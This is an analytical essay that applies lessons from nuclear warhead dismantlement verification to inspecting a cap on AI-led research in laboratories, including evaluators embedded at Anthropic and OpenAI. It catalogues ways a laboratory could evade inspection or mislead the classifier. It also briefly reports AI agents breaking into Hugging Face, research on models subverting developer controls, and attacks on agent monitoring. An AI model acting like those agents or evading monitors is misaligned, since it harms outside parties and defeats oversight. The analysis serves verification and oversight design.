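The best evidence that an object is a real warhead is usually where it came from. Suppose a country has 40 missiles ready to fire, each with one warhead, and the inspector picks a missile at short notice. To have a one in four chance of the inspector picking a dummy, the host would have to put dummies on ten missiles, giving up a quarter of its deployed force. The inspector would still need to know which object on the missile was the warhead, because missiles can also carry decoys. Britain's Chevaline system, in service until the mid-1990s, included decoys to get past Moscow's missile defences,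 as Plant (2019) notes in *The Disarmament Laboratory*.

The host could also swap the warhead on its way from the missile to the dismantlement plant. A *chain of custody* guards against this with seals, surveillance and records at every step. If the chain is unbroken, the object that reaches the plant is the one that came off the missile. A warhead that has been in a bunker for ten years can't be traced to a missile this way, so the host has to offer other evidence of its origin.

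Part of that evidence is the host's declaration of what it has and where. Inspectors can pick an entry at random and ask to see the item, but this tests only what is on the list. Suppose a country declares 50 bunkers and keeps undeclared warheads in one of them. An inspector who searches five at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing that one. If the warheads are in an undeclared 51st bunker, random visits to declared bunkers will never find them. Inspectors then need evidence that doesn't come from the host, such as satellite images.

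### Glitter, seals and a swept room

For their first exercises, Norway and Britain invented a treaty between two fictional countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which had none. Torland had ten "Odin" bombs left and invited Luvania to check the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real roles partly so that each could see the problem from the other's side. British inspectors toured Norway's mock weapons plant in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement.

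According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), the partners' paper for that year's NPT review conference, the inspectors protected the chain of custody as follows:

1. They swept the dismantlement area with gamma-ray and neutron detectors to make sure that it contained no hidden radioactive material. Using both made it harder for the host to shield a source.
2. They put seals inside the area to show whether anyone had removed material.
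3. They checked all people, equipment and containers going in or out, except the sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
4. After each stage of the dismantlement, the information barrier confirmed the container that was supposed to hold the radioactive part. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive.
5. They sealed the confirmed container for its next move, and swept the area again at the end.

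The fourth step accounts for all the material without revealing a secret. An empty box contains nothing secret, so inspectors can measure it openly. If one radioactive item entered a clean room, one container passes, and everything else is empty, then no material has gone missing.

The host supplied the seals, so it could have kept duplicates and swapped them in. To guard against this, the inspectors added glitter in an adhesive, which set in a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They photographed each seal and later compared photographs by switching quickly between them on a screen, which makes any change easy to see.

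The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. The barrier gave a green light for the cobalt source all four times. But the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Some had seen its outer casing, and Torland had given them redacted papers with serial numbers, dates and signatures. The partners concluded that such papers have limited value unless measurements and other evidence support them.

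The inspectors' confidence in the chain of custody is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal properly. The inspectors couldn't seal the dismantlement tools because workers needed them, and the host had covered some of these tools, so the covers could have hidden a shielded container. The players noticed several moments when Torland could have diverted material, although it couldn't have planned for them. Both teams understood the exercise to be collaborative. In Field Test 34, the organisers did try to deceive the inspectors, who missed nearly every attempt.

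At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The partners also warned that answers that are harmless on their own can become sensitive when combined. They suggested that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen them all.

### Seventy-five minutes in a British facility

In December 2010 the partners tried a less friendly version. Britain now played Torland at a site of its Atomic Weapons Establishment, in a low-security building that staff had set up to resemble part of a weapons complex. The planners told the British team to put security first, to act as if it had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests instead of offering help. The Norwegian team included former chemical weapons inspectors.

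The Norwegians wanted to prepare for a later inspection by learning how the building fitted into the dismantlement process and where someone might remove material. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom*, the partners' paper on the exercise, records how the host responded to their requests:

| The inspectors asked for | The host's response |
|---|---|
| Plans of the buildings | Refused, because the layout was part of the site's physical security |
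| A satellite-navigation reading of the location | Refused; even the host's own staff could not take one |
| Details of transport | Refused, including the vehicles and the timetable |
| How the container was built | Refused, because the container helped to protect the weapon |
| Background radiation readings | Deferred to later technical talks |
| A way to check the host's seals | Agreed to random selection |

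The teams also misunderstood each other. The "storage/receipt facility" was an area the host had set aside for inspections, but the inspectors took it to be the long-term store. The host then limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing explosives and radiation safety, although it also wanted a visit that was easy to manage. The host counted time in the whole building, including the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing, while the inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container. As a result, they spent much of their time changing clothes.

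The inspectors saw the container, but they had to stay on marked walkways and couldn't identify routes for removing material. They didn't know how the container was built, so they couldn't judge whether the seals or a future radiation measurement would work. They left with low confidence in what they had learned.

The seals provided the best test of random selection. The inspectors chose two sets from the host's supply, took one away to destroy and analyse, and left the other for use on the container. This gave them some confidence in the seals, but custody of the second set failed. The host held it in a clear bag that the inspectors were supposed to watch, and both teams lost sight of it at points during a short walk through a building.

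The partners credited the higher confidence in 2009 to a cooperative host. This is plausible, but the effect of cooperation is hard to separate from the other differences between the exercises. The 2010 exercise had different inspectors, a different site and a different task, and lasted three days, only one of them on site. It better supports a narrower finding, that a host can follow its security rules honestly and still leave inspectors unable to say whether cheating was possible. Norwegian participants later told Plant that the exercise had convinced them the security complications their British colleagues raised were real.

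Torland's ten bombs were already in storage, so the inspectors couldn't take one from a deployed aircraft or missile. They asked to see all ten, which would have confirmed the number of objects but not that any of them was a bomb.

### When a seal breaks and everyone is friendly

The exercises left the partners unsure what "high confidence" meant. They worked with King's College London to run six exercises for students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt, using facilities at a research reactor site in Norway. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes tightly controlled simulations that isolated the human side of an inspection. The researchers gave the students questionnaires, interviewed them and recorded their reactions during the simulations.

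The King's College team distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief that the other side means well. Norway and the United Kingdom pointed out in 2015 that a state can have either without the other. It may trust a partner completely but have no way to detect cheating, or distrust a rival but be sure of catching it if it cheats.

*Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a 2018 book by Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, reports the results. In the scenario, as Brunts (2020) describes it in a review of the book, inspectors visit a dismantlement plant where the chain of custody has broken. They discuss the cause with the host and negotiate whether they can accept the gap, although nobody can now observe what happened during it. The researchers found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" in how participants filled such gaps. They cautioned that their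 conclusions were not exhaustive and that adversarial relationships and deception needed more study.

That limit matters because a dishonest host can be as pleasant as an honest one. In 2009 the two teams grew friendlier over the week, which made the work easier. The partners later warned that people may mistake trust in each other for confidence in the process, and concluded that an inspection system must produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other. The student exercises are good evidence that human relations affect an inspector's judgement, but they can't show how often that judgement would be wrong.

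### LETTERPRESS

Later exercises used more realistic objects. In 2011 British and American specialists monitored the dismantlement of a detailed mock-up at Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. According to Plant, the mock-up contained real fissile material and simulated explosives.

Six years later Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. They used cases and containers from the WE177, a British nuclear bomb that left service in 1998, and followed realistic handling procedures. In the scenario, warheads were being withdrawn from deployment rather than dismantled. The initialisation problem is easier to solve at this earlier stage, because inspectors can still see where a weapon came from.

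LETTERPRESS also dealt with finding all the items. Swedish diplomats said in a statement for the four countries, published on Sweden Abroad, that the players tested chain of custody through storage and transport, managed access, and ways to confirm that the site's declaration was complete. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a multinational inspection body succeeded within the exercise and that countries with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute.

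Outsiders can't easily judge that success. In 2019 Plant found only general briefings and no detailed public report like those on the UK-Norway exercises. He also noticed that the four countries had first promised a model verification protocol, which would set out how inspections should work, but by 2018 offered only "model verification strategies". He wondered whether the vaguer wording suited Britain and the United States better. If so, governments were reluctant to write down detailed rules even for an imaginary country.

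### What a laboratory would have to settle first

*Managed access* means planned limits on where inspectors go and what they see. After the 2010 exercise, Norway and Britain advised parties to agree on procedures well before a visit, because a cautious host imposes more restrictions when access is improvised. They also expected that inspectors would need several preparatory visits, and that domestic regulators might have to approve changes to a site's normal procedures.

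An AI laboratory would need a similar plan. It could cover the screens in a machine room while inspectors count the chips, or let inspectors ask a researcher who approved an experiment but not what it found. The parties would have to decide who may attend the interview and who checks the inspector's notes. The laboratory should also consider all the requests together. A list of job titles, the number of chips assigned to each team and the dates of large runs might each look harmless, but together they could reveal the laboratory's research direction to a rival.

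Definitions could change the result of an inspection even if every record were accurate. Suppose a laboratory uses a million chip-hours on its own machines for research in a quarter, and AI led 260,000 of them. It also rents 500,000 chip-hours, of which AI led 400,000. If "the laboratory's research" means only work on its own machines, AI's share is 26 per cent. If it includes work on rented machines, the share is 660,000 out of 1.5 million, or 44 per cent. The laboratory would therefore meet a cap of 30 per cent only under the first definition.

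Inspectors would also need context beyond the records they sample. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024), in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification*, treat treaty verification as a whole-system problem in which even a state that means to comply will probably want to disclose as little as possible. A single agent session is like one sealed container. To know whether the session is typical, an inspector needs to know what other projects exist, which machines they use and who works on them.

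Inspectors can look for gaps in the records by comparing the computing time available at a site with the time accounted for. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Suppose the committed records account for 20.5 million of these, and logs of idle time and repairs for another 0.9 million. The missing 200,000 chip-hours equal about 93 chips running all quarter. Inspectors can then ask about that specific gap. Like the sweep of the room in 2009, this check covers only the declared site.

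The initialisation problem has a partial solution for a registered model. Inspectors could take the reference copy, at a time they choose, from a machine running the laboratory's research agents. A laboratory that used a weak dummy model there would harm its own work, just as a country would harm itself by putting dummy warheads on its missiles. But copying a model is far easier than building a warhead, so the laboratory could run the dummy on the machines that inspectors can reach and a better model elsewhere.

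A warhead on a deployed missile is likely to be genuine because the state depends on it. Work records offer no similar assurance, since a laboratory doesn't depend on any particular conversation being genuine and could stage one with little effort.

### How AI research could escape inspection

A laboratory that wanted to hide AI-led research could move the work out of view or make the visible records misleading. The ratings below are judgements of how well each cross-check would work against a determined host, because nobody has tested them together in a laboratory.

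| Type of evasion | Best available cross-check | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared computers | Chip sales records, power use and site visits | Strong for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Rented computers | The provider's own bills and usage logs | Fairly strong if the provider is independent and within the treaty |
| Work at a partner firm | Contracts, payments and interviews | Weak unless the treaty covers the partner |
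| Research under another label | Sampling all work, whatever its label | Fairly strong for frequent relabelling |
| Approvals signed without reading | Timing, interviews and test cases | Moderate for a habit, weak for one approval |
| Records written for the inspector | Comparison with independent records, and whistleblowers | Weak for one record, better for a long deception |

Physical evidence is most useful against undeclared computers. If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a hidden site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to conceal. A site with 500 chips would need only 0.75 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Inspectors could also compare the serial numbers of the chips that makers had sold to the laboratory with those of the chips in its racks. This would reveal missing chips,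 but not chips that the laboratory had bought through someone else.

Power measurements would be almost useless for finding rented computers, because the data centre is a legitimate business with many customers. But the company that owns it keeps a record of what each customer used, and the laboratory can't edit that record. The record is a weaker check if the laboratory rents through an intermediary, or if the provider is in a country outside the treaty or depends on the laboratory for most of its income.

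A partner firm's involvement is harder still to detect. Its agents could plan an experiment and send the plan to the laboratory, where a researcher types it in as her own. The plan would then count as human input when the work is replayed in the sealed room. Contracts and payments might show that the two companies work together, and an interviewer might notice that the researcher can't explain the plan, but neither would establish who wrote it. The most direct remedy is to make the partner declare its research too, but the laboratory's declaration has to name the partner first.

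Relabelling is easier to deal with, provided the taps record everything on the monitored machines. A laboratory might label an agent's research as customer support, but the text of the session would still show the agent designing an experiment. The label doesn't affect which sessions inspectors pick if they sample from all committed traffic, whereas sampling only sessions marked "research" would in effect let the host choose what they see. Inspectors could still miss a relabelled session because it wasn't in the sample or because the AI reader misjudged it.

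### Approvals and staged records

Because commitments fix the time of each approval, inspectors can use them to spot approvals made too quickly for proper consideration. If one manager approves 400 runs in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 72 seconds for each. That pace would give inspectors a good reason to interview her, though it wouldn't prove that she read none of them.

Inspectors could go further by having a trusted person add deliberately flawed plans to the approval queue. If a manager approved all ten flawed plans, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that she normally catches fewer than about 26 per cent of similar flaws. The laboratory would have to stop any flawed plans she approved before they ran, and someone might warn her about the test. Still, the test would be a much better measure than a signature of whether people exercise control.

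Staged records are the hardest case. Staff could have the real discussion in person and then type a tidier version for the inspector, and a commitment would preserve the staged version.

Checking records against each other offers some protection. If a researcher supposedly designed an experiment on Tuesday morning, her calendar, the code's history and the building's door logs should all be consistent with that. Norway and Britain recommended this kind of approach for warheads, in which inspectors gather evidence until the declaration is the only plausible explanation for it. One false record is easy to make consistent with the rest, but a false account of a whole quarter would have to agree with thousands of details, some of them held by other companies. The protection is weaker when the laboratory keeps most of the records itself, and AI agents could make it easier to produce many false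 records that agree with each other.

Interviews and whistleblowers add evidence from people who know what happened. Interviewers should speak to both junior staff and managers, and ask about ordinary work as well as compliance. A laboratory can coach its staff, though, and employees may fear for their jobs. Whistleblowers need a safe way to contact the inspector without revealing technical secrets the inspector has no right to know.

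A deception is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87 per cent with 200 people and just under 10 per cent with ten. Real employees don't decide independently, since they share loyalties and fears, so these figures only illustrate the effect of numbers. This effect puts inspectors at a disadvantage under a rule on AI-led research, because fewer people need to know about the work when AI agents do more of it.

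## Reading the result and handling a failed test

Even when the sealed room has received all the right records, the parties still have to decide what the result means. The program that reads the records will make mistakes, and some of those mistakes will look like cheating.

### A thousand research tasks

A hypothetical laboratory claims that AI led fewer than 10 per cent of its research tasks last quarter, under the agreed coding rule. In the room, an AI classifier labels 1,000 tasks picked at random from the committed records. In earlier tests, the classifier correctly labelled 90 per cent of AI-led tasks and 95 per cent of the others.

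Suppose the true share is 5 per cent. The sample then has about 50 AI-led tasks, of which the classifier flags 45. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 human-led tasks, or about 47. In total it flags about 9.3 per cent of the sample. Anyone who took that figure as the true share would think the laboratory was close to the cap, although more than half of the flags are wrong.

The parties can correct for this because they know the error rates:

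true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Another sample would give a slightly different result. The standard error of the flagged share is √(0.0925 × 0.9075 / 1,000), or 0.92 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85, as in the correction, raises it to about 1.1 points. The corrected figure will therefore usually fall between about 3 and 7 per cent.

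### When the error rates are wrong

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the classifier really clears 92 per cent of human-led tasks instead of 95, it flags 121 tasks. The parties still subtract 5 per cent for false alarms, so they get a corrected share of about 8.4 per cent. The laboratory hasn't changed anything, but it now appears to be just under the cap. A sample of 10,000 tasks would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would be almost exactly as wrong.

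A mistake of the same size in the catch rate would hardly matter. If the classifier caught 87 per cent of AI-led tasks instead of 90, the corrected share would be 4.8 per cent. Human-led tasks outnumber AI-led ones by 19 to 1 in this laboratory, so a small change in the rate at which the classifier flags them affects the total number of flags much more than the same change for AI-led tasks would.

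To measure the clearing rate, the parties need tasks whose correct labels they already know. Labelling 200 human-led tasks would leave the rate uncertain by about 1.5 points, which would make the corrected share uncertain by about 1.7 points, more than the sampling error. With 1,000 labelled tasks, the uncertainty in the share would fall to about 0.8 points.

Neither party should label the tasks alone, because each could gain from mislabelling them. If the laboratory labels some AI-led tasks as human-led, the classifier's correct flags on them count as false alarms, and its clearing rate appears to be 92 per cent when it is really 95. The parties will then subtract too much for false alarms, and a laboratory with a true share of 12 per cent will appear to have 8.8. An inspector could raise the apparent share by labelling borderline tasks as AI-led. It would be fairer for people from both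 sides to label the same tasks separately and compare their answers before anyone runs the classifier.

The labelled tasks must also resemble the quarter's real work. A laboratory will prefer to share old projects, but a classifier that is accurate on last year's logs may misclassify logs from this year's agents. A dishonest laboratory could also write its records to mislead the classifier. If that cut the catch rate on its real records to 50 per cent, a laboratory with a true share of 15 per cent would appear to have 7.9 per cent. The parties wouldn't detect the drop by using only honest test tasks, so they should include some that another team has rewritten to mislead the classifier.

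### Setting the pass mark

Moving the pass mark reduces one party's risk but raises the other's, as it does when testing a warhead's isotope ratio. The table shows the chance of passing for laboratories with different true shares, assuming the error rates are right.

| Passes if the corrected share is below | True share 5% | True share 8% | True share 10% | True share 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (118 flags) | 99.7% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
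| 9% (about 126 flags) | Over 99.9% | 80% | 22% | 1% |
| 10% (135 flags) | Over 99.9% | 95% | 50% | 7% |

Setting the pass mark at the cap of 10 per cent would be generous to the laboratory, because a laboratory exactly at the cap would pass half the time. A pass mark of 8 per cent would protect the inspector much better, but a laboratory with a true share of 8 per cent, which complies with the treaty, would fail in half of all quarters on average. To be safe, it would have to keep its true share nearer 5 per cent. The effective cap would therefore be about 6 per cent rather than the 10 per cent the parties negotiated.

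A larger sample would narrow this gap. With 4,000 tasks and a mark of 9 per cent, a laboratory at the cap would still pass only 6 per cent of the time, while one at 8 per cent would pass 95 per cent of the time. The extra computing is probably worth it, provided the parties also label more test tasks.

Even with a mark of 8 per cent and a true share of 5 per cent, honest laboratories will sometimes fail. If 20 of them took the test every quarter for five years, about one of the 400 tests would be a false alarm. If the classifier's clearing rate had slipped to 92 per cent, the same laboratories would fail about 60 per cent of their tests. An inspector who believes that one laboratory in 20 has a true share of 12 per cent and the rest are at 5 per cent should expect about 95 per cent of failures to come from the laboratories at 12 per cent if the classifier is accurate, but only about 8 per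 cent if its clearing rate is 92 per cent.

### What a bare "fail" leaves out

In the next quarter, the classifier flags 152 tasks. The corrected share is 12 per cent, and the room releases the word "fail". AI may have led 12 per cent of the tasks. Or the true share may still be 5 per cent, and new agent software may have changed the logs so that the classifier clears only 89 per cent of human-led tasks. In that case, the laboratory may know that its software caused the failure but be unable to prove it without describing the software, which is the kind of secret the barrier is meant to protect.

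Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from attempted cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or a program error in an unusual case. A host that can plausibly blame every anomaly on a malfunction is less deterred by the threat of detection, but if the inspector treats every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. He cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

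Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms and their causes. He also wants them to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He doesn't work out the steps, and he asks what the field could learn from inspectors of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

In the example, the room's other checks would not help the parties find the cause. Every record is present, every fingerprint matches, and all the computers produce the same wrong result because they run the same classifier.

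The nuclear work offers only a little guidance on failed tests. The American attribute cabinet had a fault light, the Princeton group allowed for a second measurement, and the King's College students negotiated over a broken chain of custody. None of this work appears to have produced an agreed procedure for an item that fails twice.

### A ladder of responses

The parties could fill that gap with a fixed sequence of responses, starting with those that reveal least.

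The parties can **repeat the test**, but they need a new sample, because running the same classifier on the same 1,000 tasks would give the same answer. They should add the new tasks to the old ones instead of replacing them. If a laboratory at the cap could clear itself by passing on either sample alone, its chance of escaping would rise from 6 to 11 per cent. If the decision after a first failure depended on all 2,000 tasks, the chance would be at most about 7 per cent. A repeat helps only with bad luck in the sampling, because a classifier that misreads the laboratory's logs will misread them in the new sample too.

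**Checking with a second classifier.** Before replacing the classifier, the parties can run it again on the jointly labelled tasks. An accurate classifier should flag about 50 of 1,000 human-led tasks, plus or minus 7, while one that now cleared only 89 per cent would flag about 110. But this check will miss errors caused by the new software if none of the labelled tasks came from it. In that case, the parties could run another developer's classifier on the original sample. If its result is 5 per cent, the first classifier is probably at fault. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, since language models trained in similar ways may make the same errors.

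After a failed test, the room could release a little more information, such as the number of flags or whether most of them came from one version of the agent software. Cankaya suggests that after a violation the room could identify the suspicious records by their hashes, so the inspector would know which records to ask about without seeing their contents. The host needs to agree to the form of these answers before the first inspection, because an inspector who could invent a new question after each failure would have a reason to hope for failures.

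**A neutral party could read a sample of the flagged tasks.** A few people whom both sides accept would read 20 of the 152, chosen at random. If AI really led 12 per cent of the laboratory's work, about 14 of the 20 should be AI-led. If the true share is 5 per cent and the classifier is at fault, about 6 should be. Chance would shift either number by about two, so the readers could probably tell the two cases apart in a day or two, which the device could not do. The drawback is that outsiders would see 20 of the laboratory's projects.

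A neutral place may be easier to find than neutral people. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by all parties, that runs privacy-preserving computations, and they consider putting it on neutral ground. They think that with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. A neutral data centre would make it harder for the host to tamper with the classifier, but it would not make the classifier more accurate at assessing research.

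Inspectors could interview the researchers named in the flagged tasks and watch how they work with the new agents. This step is the most likely to reveal what happened, but also the most likely to expose secrets.

The parties also have to settle what happens if the host refuses a step. If refusal carries no penalty, a laboratory that has broken the cap will refuse as soon as a step threatens to expose it. If refusal counts as a breach, an honest laboratory may have to choose between losing a valuable secret and being accused of cheating. A milder penalty might work better, such as a sample of 4,000 tasks and a lower cap for the next two quarters. Each step would also need a deadline, or the laboratory could stall until the result no longer mattered.

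### Outsiders already inside the laboratories

The last two steps require people the laboratory will let in. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

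Anthropic has since gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

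Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that partnership, that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor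 training.

These terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's agreement with METR. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it may not publish results about internal-only models. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors can't read internal Slack messages and that OpenAI approves in advance whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of access to Slack messages would matter for a cap on AI-led research, since Anthropic used them to calculate its own AI-led share. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its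 own safety commitments.

Two broader arrangements involve auditors. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in late September includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Illinois, a law called SB 315 requires audits, with the first due in 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the clause, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law.

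| Arrangement | Access | Could it check a cap on AI-led work? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk assessors | Probably, if Anthropic agreed to the task |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Not under the current projects |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's agreements | Only if a company chose to include it |
| Illinois SB 315 | What an auditor needs to judge compliance, in principle | Only if the cap became part of what the law requires |

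None of these arrangements appears to include an information barrier. OpenAI's protocols mention a secure, on-site environment, but its assessors are people who read material and write reports. The companies protect their secrets mainly by limiting what assessors may see and publish.

Like an information barrier, redaction controls what information leaves the building, but it gives the host more power. A barrier's possible answers are fixed before the measurement, so a host can't suppress "fail" once it has seen the result. With redaction, the host reads the report before choosing what to redact. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

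The closest thing to an information barrier in current AI testing protects the evaluator's secrets rather than the laboratory's. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a secure computation that tested a Google model in just over a minute without letting Google see the evaluator's questions. This is encouraging for small, well-defined tests, but scoring a model's answers is much easier than deciding who led a research project.

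### A trusted auditor or a barrier

A laboratory could avoid most of this machinery by letting auditors bound to secrecy read the 1,000 tasks. At 20 minutes per task, the reading would take 333 hours, so a team of six could finish in about a week and a half, or in three weeks if two people read every task. The readers could ask a researcher what an unclear message meant, and they would give reasons for a failed test.

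Auditors could also notice things that the barrier's question doesn't cover. Suppose AI led only 5 per cent of the tasks, but those tasks produced every important improvement in the laboratory's new model. The barrier would release "pass", but an auditor could report that the laboratory had met the cap while giving its most important work to AI.

Auditors would also be cheaper than a verification system. If six auditors cost $300,000 each per year, the total is $1.8 million a year. A company with 200,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each has spent $6 billion on them. Cankaya considers 1 per cent of chip spending ideal for a verification system, which here would be $60 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that system could check many other rules, but it would be a poor purchase for this rule alone.

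Using human readers doesn't remove the measurement problem, because they will also disagree about borderline tasks. The parties therefore still need examples they have labelled together. For bigger investigations, they will have to use AI readers again. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, found that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

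Auditors are also a risk to secrecy, because they remember what they read. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees supervise them and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. Charnock and colleagues add cooling-off periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, and limits on what evaluators take off site. Banks and nuclear power stations already admit outside inspectors, so these precautions are probably good enough for a domestic rule.

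Independence is harder to secure while companies choose their own evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. A regulator that appointed the evaluators and decided what they could access would solve much of this problem without new technology.

Most of the auditor's advantages disappear between rival governments. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American non-profit that Anthropic had invited in, and Anthropic would not give Chinese inspectors an employee's access. In that case, a barrier could handle the routine checks, and people would enter only after the earlier steps had failed to explain a result. The barrier would have to be far better tested than any available now.

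A small barrier could be useful much sooner where an auditor is already working. METR can't read Anthropic's customer data, so a laboratory audited under similar terms could hide research by labelling it as customer traffic. A classifier approved by both sides could read a random sample of that traffic inside the company and release only the number of sessions that looked like the laboratory's own research. METR could test the classifier beforehand on invented sessions.
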